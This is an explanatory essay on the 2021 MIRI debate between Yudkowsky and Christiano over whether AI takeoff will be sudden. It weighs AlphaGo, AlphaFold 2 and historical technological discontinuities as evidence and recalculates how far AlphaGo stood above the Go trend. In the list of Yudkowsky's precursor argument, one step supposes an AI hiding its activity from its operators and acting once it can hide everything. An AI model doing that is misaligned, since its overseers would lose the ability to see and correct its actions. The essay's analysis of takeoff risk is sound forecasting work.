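# AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and other machine-learning milestones as evidence for or against sudden AI progress in the 2021 MIRI debates

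## The 2021 debate and the question the milestones were meant to settle

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of very capable AI, hosted a long series of written conversations in which the speed of takeoff was one of the main points in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, held the discontinuity position. He expected an abrupt takeoff, starting from a prototype whose weaker versions had done little in the world. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier worked at OpenAI, held the gradualist position that AI's abilities and usefulness would grow by foreseeable steps, even if the growth eventually became very fast. Both cited machine-learning systems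 of the preceding years as evidence, above all the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2.

The conversations ran on Discord from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the opening exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who had recently moved to OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind took part in later ones. According to MIRI's index of the logs, the main argument about takeoff took place on 14 and 15 September. Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky on 20 September, Shulman took up the same subject the next day, and Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to it between 19 October and 27 November.

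Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them in order as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The first appeared in November 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the central takeoff log on 22 November. The last had appeared by 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and several participants answered questions from the public on 2 March. According to the introduction to the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, the transcripts are a complete record of several channels, with little changed beyond typos and a few confusing sentences. Because they are chat messages, some typed after midnight, a single line from them deserves less weight than a line from a finished essay.

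### Takeoff, FOOM and the test of world output

CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, meaning when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, meaning how quickly its power and its effects on society grow after that. Yudkowsky uses the word FOOM for a very fast takeoff, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the improvement to make further ones, and so goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time.

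Christiano had set out the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", where he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting years of growth at a rate unprecedented in modern history before growth became far faster still.

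The argument behind the test is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal. Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by spending half that sum on an AI that could only transform it.

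This view was usually called "slow takeoff", which is misleading. In the September log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano describes a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. He says the next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even this continuous takeoff is much faster than mainstream views allow. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a sharp one. Christiano also told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

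Yudkowsky expected the test to fail. His main expectation, he wrote, was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He agreed that there would be precursors, since on close inspection there always are, but denied that their effects had to be in proportion. His favourite comparison was the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each fission causes on average 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies away, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. After ten thousand generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor, though the two piles of uranium are almost identical. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself would cross a similar threshold.

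His second reason was that regulators and large organisations would keep moderately powerful AI from having much economic effect. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, he argued, but getting permission to sell it took years. A company might build a true self-driving car with the same technology that ends the world, and the world might end before regulators approved the car. If he is right, world output would stay close to its trend whether or not AI was improving smoothly.

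This second argument exposes a weakness in the test that others had also found through different arguments. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* imagines an AI sector that grows steadily but starts as a small part of the economy. It shows up in world output only when it is nearly transformative, so a gradual technology fails Christiano's test. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more generally to using output to measure what matters about AI. History offers little help in judging how unusual it would be to fail the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for a doubling with no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture and for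 which records are sparse.

The practical stakes were still large. If takeoff is gradual, as Alexander explains, people will see it coming and can test systems somewhat below human level and involve governments before the danger is acute. If it is sudden, whoever builds the first dangerous system will need to have methods for controlling it ready beforehand, without having tried them on anything comparable.

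Christiano spent much of the September conversation looking for bets about the next few years, but found few, even though his views and Yudkowsky's were so different. By the end of the evening he had concluded that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if somebody could do so with a model that ended the world. Christiano suggested betting on whether there would be a year of 10% growth in world output "before doom", but noticed at once that Yudkowsky could not collect on his side of the bet until doom had arrived. Because they had found so few near-term predictions to bet on, both men relied on past events to make their case.

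### The systems

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Computer programs stayed below professional level until 2015 because Go has far more possible moves at each turn than chess, and because counting the stones doesn't show who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks (programs that adjust a very large number of internal settings in response to examples) to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. It combined these networks with a search that looked ahead along the suggested lines of play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one.

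The original AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. A few weeks later, DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with AlphaZero. Christiano uses all three names in the logs when he disputes the size of the jump, so it is not always clear which program he means.

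AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the order of the molecules in the chain. In CASP, a blind test held every two years, research groups predict structures that nobody has yet published. DeepMind came first in 2018 with the original AlphaFold. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2, which predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

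The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for machine translation. It lets a network relate every word in a passage directly to the other words, and it suits hardware that does many calculations at once, which makes training on enormous quantities of text practical. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, a language model, or program that predicts how a piece of text continues. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion adjustable settings, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. Given a few examples in its input, it could attempt translation, simple arithmetic or question answering without further training.

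Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on publicly available code so that it could write short programs from descriptions in English. OpenAI had released it only in the summer of 2021, and the debaters disagreed about whether it was useful yet. A group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing released EfficientZero at the end of October 2021, while the conversations were still going on. It learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of practice in each, far less than earlier programs had usually needed, and on average it scored above human testers.

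### Three uses of a milestone

Yudkowsky brought several of these systems into the debate in response to Christiano's 2018 essay. In a section on "secret sauce", meaning some missing insight that would suddenly make AI powerful, Christiano had written that such insights seemed historically uncommon and had asked believers in a fast takeoff for their best examples. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay as he read it on 14 September, replied with a series of rhetorical questions that named humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, and AlphaFold 2, which had startled specialists even after the surprise of the first AlphaFold. He cited transformers and text prediction in response to Christiano's claim that past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. GPT-3 and Codex came up the same evening.

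The same examples then did three different jobs, often within a few lines of each other.

Yudkowsky first used the milestones as proof that jumps can happen. He was attacking an inference he found throughout the essay, that a precursor with 95% of the technology ought to have at least a sizeable fraction of the effect. AlphaGo, he said, contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. One example is enough to show that the inference can fail, and he claimed no more than that for his imagined scenarios, which he described as models that nobody had ruled out. But the inference has two steps, from technology to ability and from ability to impact on the world. AlphaGo bears only on the first, because playing Go better changes very little outside Go. Christiano was asking about the second when he said there ought to be some precedent for "weird powerful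 prototypes" that go straight from doing nothing to doing something impactful. Yudkowsky's examples for that step came mostly from other cases, such as Bitcoin, which had no forerunner a year earlier with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's list is almost no evidence of how often jumps happen, because he compiled it in reply to a request for striking cases. Estimating a base rate also requires counting the technologies that did not jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes this approach. It concludes that large jumps in technology are rare, then considers whether there are special reasons to expect one near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities. It also excludes cases in which a measure rises above zero for the first time, because this happens once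 to every measure that starts at zero. That would exclude a good part of Yudkowsky's list, including the first aeroplane that flew and arguably the first nuclear pile that sustained a chain reaction.

Christiano's own examples supported gradual progress. In the 20 September discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he accused Yudkowsky of overestimating AlphaGo's jump and asked him to picture a graph of the quality of chess engines over time. He had already granted that sudden gains happen constantly in individual AI projects, but he thought them rare at the leading edge, where people have already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists had chosen a convenient comparison class, competitive manufacturing with its many small gains, and had never argued that AI belonged in it. Alexander calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers an analogy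 with another analogy. The complaint seems fair to me, but it applies to both sides, because we can learn about AI from a count of past jumps only if somebody first says which past technologies AI resembles, and why.

Yudkowsky also treated the milestones as a record of whose way of forecasting works. He wrote that people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the same sort who had accepted the economist Robin Hanson's gradualist arguments in 2008 and were then "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano answered that nobody can be caught flat-footed by a rival theory that made no prediction. To the extent he could extract predictions about 2015 to 2020 from Yudkowsky's views, he thought they were more wrong than right. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that events in those years had gone further in his direction than he had expected, and he counted that as his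 own error.

A track record of predictions requires statements made before the event that are specific enough to be proven wrong, and a large jump in Go does not supply these by itself. Christiano was willing to accept that he and Yudkowsky might really disagree only about the last stage before takeoff, which no early evidence could settle. But he told Yudkowsky that, in that case, Yudkowsky should not claim that his own worldview had led to great predictions or that Christiano's had led to bad ones.

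## How to measure a discontinuity

Whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 count as jumps depends on which quantity is measured and which earlier trend it is compared with. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, revised until 2020), by Katja Grace and three colleagues, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what an extrapolation of the past would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Christiano used the same unit in September 2021 when he estimated how far ahead of schedule DeepMind's Go programs were.

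### Counting in years

Suppose that a metric stood at y₀ in year t₀, when somebody last recorded it, and reaches y₁ in year t₁. Before t₀ it had been rising by r units a year. The size of the discontinuity is then

D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the gain, minus the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The old trend would have taken 100 years to produce that gain of 200 units, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a metric that has been growing by a steady percentage, the calculation uses logarithms: D = ln(y₁/y₀)/g − (t₁ − t₀), where the metric goes from y₀ at time t₀ to y₁ at time t₁, and g is the earlier growth rate, continuously compounded.

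Because of the subtraction, a metric that does not change for a century and then makes up all the missing progress in a day scores zero, though observers would probably call that jump sudden.

The value of r depends on judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers chose a stretch of past data for each point, decided whether it looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and took the average rate between its first and last points. Suppose the metric in the example stood at 500 fifty years before it reached 600, and at 560 ten years before. A straight line through the fifty years rises by 2 units a year and gives the 95 years above, while an exponential through the same period gives about 74. A straight line through only the last ten years rises by 4 units a year and gives 45 years, while an exponential through those ten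 years gives about 37.

In real cases, the size of a discontinuity can depend even more on which trend is fitted to the earlier data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of the usual kind of trend. But the Royal Navy's warships, which she used as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a definite date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Land speed records contain no jumps of more than ten years if a single straight line is fitted to the whole series, but four such jumps if several lines are allowed.

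The choice of metric matters at least as much, as nuclear weapons show. Over about a thousand years, the energy of explosives had risen from roughly half that of the same weight of TNT to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times the energy of the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other fits to the earlier trend. But AI Impacts could find no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

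In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that physics alone does not account for the suddenness of the atomic bomb, because scaling up uranium and plutonium production was part of the progress. Another objected to picking the metric and the time window to fit a narrative. Energy per weight matters to a government that fears a single aircraft, while cost matters to one that wants the most destruction from a fixed budget, so neither metric is simply the correct one. But choosing the metric after seeing the data can make many jumps appear or disappear.

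### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to cotton gins. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the trends, and 39 were large. Many depended on sparse or noisy records, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called these robust.

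Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's First World War Paris Gun, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor of 1987. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, contained a jump of even ten years, but the image recognition trend was based on only two years of earlier competitions.

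These figures offer some support to both sides of the debate. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. But AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Even these trends averaged only about one large robust jump per thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category. For comparison, it assumes that only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would bring the share down to 8% of the 50 technologies.

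Early flight brought less sudden progress in airspeed than its reputation suggests. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend only once, in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead. The 1919 Atlantic crossing, by contrast, was 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload across the ocean, more because of range than speed.

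### Jumps, changes of pace and smooth acceleration

A metric can jump and then continue much as before, or it can start growing faster without any single point being far above the trend. Ship size jumped with the *Great Eastern*, and about forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a larger ship. Growth in the number of books produced in western Europe sped up soon after the invention of the printing press, when the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

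Discontinuities often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the superconductor discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature by as much as 140 years of earlier progress, and the rate of progress changed from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern is real, a discontinuity is a reason to expect more fast progress after it.

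Growth can also become extremely fast without a jump, as Christiano's example of shrinking doubling times shows. If AI output doubles in six months once AI takes over the work of improving AI, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, the times add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of a year. This sum never exceeds one year, so output would pass any level within a year of the handover while still going through every level in between. Real growth would reach some limit first, but the arithmetic explains how a gradualist can expect a takeoff lasting months.

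Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and warns that very dangerous abilities might appear suddenly. It adds that its analysis doesn't depend on discontinuous jumps.

Smooth acceleration can also register as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method, which normally extrapolates along a straight line or an exponential. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships has eleven discontinuities when measured against those fits and none against a hyperbola. Somebody who applied the usual fits to the takeoff Christiano imagines would report repeated discontinuities in a curve that he would consider smooth.

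### Technique, capability and impact

The first intercontinental missile illustrates how gradual improvement in a technique can produce a jump in capability. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots. Rockets could therefore improve a little every year without affecting the speed record for carrying a weapon across the ocean, which stood at 288 knots in 1945. The first rocket able to make the crossing had to be many times faster than that. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equivalent to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had caused a similar jump in 1919. They had been faster than ships for years, but they could not set an Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

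A jump in capability may have little impact. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for anything over about 1,400 words, and it worked for only about a month. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years.

Capability can also rise steadily while its main effects come late. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later version of the MIRI view. It grants that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which heights on those lines correspond to important events in the world.

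### The 95% precursor

Yudkowsky's attack on the inference from technology to effect, in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a world-changing AI there will be one that contains almost all of the same technology.
2. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability.
3. An AI with 95% of the ability need not have a proportionate effect, because circumstances can reward only the last few per cent. If it can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, it has reason to wait. If it can hide everything, it has reason to act.
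4. An AI that can improve itself may turn a small lead in design into a very large lead in ability.
5. So a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact.

The argument shows that impact need not increase in step with technology, but "95% of the technology" is hard to define. One could count insights, genes, parts or months of work, and each count would give a different percentage. AI Impacts' method is of little use until someone specifies which of these to plot.

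A discontinuity can be measured against an incomplete version of the finished machine or against the machines that came before it. One reader of the logs compared Yudkowsky's idea of general AI to a locomotive with a missing part. People can push it along at perhaps 1 km/h, and with the part in place it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever settling at 20. Another reader suggested how Christiano might reply: you can't learn much about earlier machines by removing a part from a finished one, because the builders of those earlier machines didn't have the part and designed something that was useful without it.

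The history of steam engines supports the reply. The early engines of Savery and Newcomen wasted most of their energy and served as pumps, and engineers took a long time to build one that could move its own weight. Christiano himself named trains and factories among the technologies he expected AI to resemble. The best answer from Yudkowsky's side, again from a reader, was that a first version is always weak compared with its successors, but how weak it is in absolute terms depends on the technology. The first atomic bombs, for example, were weak compared with later ones but could still destroy a city.

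In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky asked whether an almost critical nuclear pile had existed before the first critical one, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." He correctly contrasted 0.999 further fissions per fission with 1.001, but left out what happens as the pile approaches the threshold. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below one, a single fission leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions. That is 20 when k is 0.95, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. A physicist who plots these totals can see the critical point coming. The approach is therefore measurable, but it brings no proportionate benefit because the pile's power remains negligible until the end. The example supports Yudkowsky on impact and Christiano on whether people can foresee the threshold.

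Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the strongest precedent and called them "the outer limit of what looks plausible". He noted that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have brought a significant but not enormous improvement in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts also doubts that the chain reaction explains the size of the jump, because nuclear reactions involve vastly more energy than chemical ones, and that gap would exist without any threshold. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build the bomb practically as soon as it realised it could. On this account, the bomb was already worth paying for when the idea arrived, so there was no period of modest investment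 in weaker versions.

For self-improving AI, Christiano replaced the threshold with a graph of how long an AI would need to go through a FOOM unaided. He guessed that this time might halve every year, so an AI that needs two years would come before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that more than two years would separate them. At one halving a year, getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 years, so the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. If the time instead fell that far within months, the faster AI would finish first, and nobody would have seen a complete slow FOOM beforehand. The nuclear pile analogy can't settle this disagreement, which is about how quickly AI would pass through the range near the threshold.

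Yudkowsky observed that the Wright brothers had built earlier prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. This is a fair example of a capability with a threshold. AI Impacts leaves such first appearances out of its count of jumps and considers separately whether a new technology might "start high", with a large effect from the beginning. It grants that the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but argues that if a high starting point mattered, some broader metric that people already cared about should also jump.

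The Flyer doesn't pass that test. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Even if it had been able to fly the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry in the process. He added that so few people had been working on it because it was unimportant. The history supports his point about impact, since 16 years passed between the first flights of a few hundred feet and the first non-stop ocean crossing.

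Yudkowsky returned to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees more than to any other case. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the environment. Christiano had already answered this in his 2018 essay. He argued that a process can steadily improve the traits it selects for while other traits change abruptly. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but engineers will be trying to make AI useful, so usefulness should grow more evenly. AI Impacts also questions whether humans owe their success to much greater individual intelligence or to language and other innovations that let groups share what they learn.

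Yudkowsky called Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance because it gave a reason why AI might go differently but didn't describe the curve it would follow. In his view, the human case shows that a small addition to an ape's design can open up many domains at once, and that evolution stumbled on the addition. The argument depends partly on biology. When Cotra asked what would change if brain size, and not some improvement in how brains work, explained most of the difference between humans and apes, he agreed that this would be "a pretty different world". Intelligence in that world would come from adding more of the same, and would be less dangerous. The human case shows that widely general designs exist. It doesn't show how long engineers in search of profit would work with less general designs first, which was the point the two men disagreed on.

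### The claim about effort, and Sputnik

In a comment on the logs, Rohin Shah limited the gradualist claim to metrics that people put a lot of effort into improving. He predicted that such metrics will grow relatively continuously, and that their trend lines become more reliable as the effort increases, provided that the effort itself stays on trend. To apply this to AI, he also had to predict that people will work hard on making AI powerful before any AI can take decisive action. He based that second prediction on what AI researchers were already trying to do and on how far existing systems seemed from being able to take such action.

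This version is easier to falsify than "smooth progress is normal", and other readers looked for exceptions. One said he would bet on a sudden jump in how long mice can live, because he expected most diseases of ageing to share a single underlying cause. Another proposed Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It looked like a leap in how far a country could deliver a nuclear weapon, when both superpowers cared a great deal about that range.

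Sputnik was a strategic shock that forced the ballistic missile to the top of the Eisenhower administration's agenda, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (2009), because a country that could launch a satellite could eventually aim a warhead almost anywhere. The R-7 missile had already given proof of that ability. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Union/Russia* dates its first successful test flight to 21 August 1957, after failures in May and July, and Sputnik's launch to 4 October. Sputnik is also absent from AI Impacts' list of jumps in altitude. The 1957 jump on that list, worth 35 years of progress, came from pellets that travelled much farther into space.

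The example still works if we use the missile instead of the satellite and measure speed instead of distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* attributes the 500-year jump in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic to the R-7. Two rich states were spending heavily on this ability, so it is a real exception to Shah's rule as he stated it. A defender of the rule could answer that engineers were working on rockets, whose speed and range may well have improved step by step, and that the jump appeared only in a record that combined rockets with aeroplanes. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump. That is a good argument that jumps can be foreseen, but it weakens the rule, because a forecaster has to choose the right trend to watch before rockets overtake aircraft.

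## How far AlphaGo stood above the trend in Go

Estimating AlphaGo's jump in years of earlier progress requires knowing how strong AlphaGo was, how strong the best Go programs before it were, and how fast those programs had been improving. DeepMind's two papers in *Nature* give reasonably good figures for both strengths. The rate of improvement comes from older, rougher records, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

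### What AlphaGo added to earlier programs

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had managed to write a good enough formula for Go. From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games (rollouts) from the current position to the end, records which moves tended to win, and concentrates later rollouts on those moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that this method had brought programs to strong amateur level.

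AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The best result from any other group was 44.4%. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against its own earlier versions. This copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while choosing moves without lookahead. An earlier network, which four of the same researchers had trained only on human games, had won 11%.

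The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because a network trained on whole games had memorised their results. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of rollouts played by the strong policy network and needed 15,000 times less computation.

During a game, the search moves down a tree of possible moves. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of that move so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favors plausible moves at first and shrinks each time they are tried. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of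 one fast rollout to score the position, then updates Q for every move that led there. When the search runs out of time, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

DeepMind ran a tournament against the latest available versions of the leading programs, including the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo, on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games. When it gave its opponents four free stones at the start, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A version running on many machines then played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of five faster informal games.

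The same paper shows how much each part contributed. AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone when it used only the policy network, only the value network or only rollouts. With any two of the three, it was stronger by between about 150 and 490 rating points, and with all three it was stronger by 961. Two of the three parts therefore gave AlphaGo between 15% and 51% of its full lead, which is some support for Yudkowsky's claim that ability need not rise in proportion to technology. However, the two-part versions were still the best Go programs in the world apart from the full program, so they were not useless precursors.

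The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks than the earlier version, and DeepMind had trained them for longer. DeepMind had also trained the new version's value network on games played by AlphaGo itself, rather than by the policy network alone as before. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

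AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it used one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions, and dropped the rollouts and the human games. It started by playing random moves. The search found better moves than the network had suggested, DeepMind trained the network to imitate them, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After 36 hours of training, it was better than the version that had beaten Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

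### What an Elo difference means

DeepMind rated all these programs on the Elo scale. If player A's rating is d points higher than player B's, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 230 points gives an expected score of 79%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. (Both *Nature* papers print the formula with e in place of 10, which would give only 64% for 230 points, so the 79% that the 2016 paper itself quotes must come from the version with 10.)

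Go players also use ranks. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. The difference between two amateurs' ranks is roughly the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs for an even game. Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with about one amateur dan, and Christiano equates them with one handicap stone at every level of play.

### Christiano's calculation

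In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached 4 or 5 dan amateur in 2012. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger four years later, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. These figures would put the first AlphaGo on the trend.

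He thought this understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype and was still improving fast. DeepMind's best system was about 8 stones stronger still, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about 3 of those stones to computing power and estimated that the system was "maybe" 6 years ahead of schedule, or 5 after allowing for inflated ratings.

Two and a half hours later he did the calculation again in Elo. The best system was about 3,200 points above "the 2012 system", and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

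3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress
16 − 5 years elapsed (2012 to 2017) = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for ratings inflated by self-play, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later addition to the message, he gave his best guess as 10 years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

Christiano calls the system AlphaZero, but the paper he links to is about AlphaGo Zero. In Go, DeepMind tested AlphaZero only against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, while Christiano's figure of 3,200 points is for the version trained for 40 days.

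The dates contain a more serious slip. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. The program about 3,200 points below it in DeepMind's results is Crazy Stone, at 1,929, which the 2016 paper lists as the 2015 version. Christiano therefore seems to have measured the gap from a 2015 program but counted the years from 2012. The same slip affects his claim that the first AlphaGo was on the trend, because AlphaGo's lead of 4 or 5 stones was over programs from the same year.

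The table applies his 200 points a year to each version of AlphaGo, with both starting dates and before any corrections.

| Version | Elo | Years of progress above Crazy Stone | Years ahead, counting from 2012 | Years ahead, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
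| Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

When AlphaGo first appeared in October 2015, it was a jump over Crazy Stone. It then gained about 2,000 points in two years, roughly five times the earlier rate on Christiano's figures, and this faster progress lasted until DeepMind stopped developing the program. Counting only the progress up to the Lee Sedol match leaves out about 44% of AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone.

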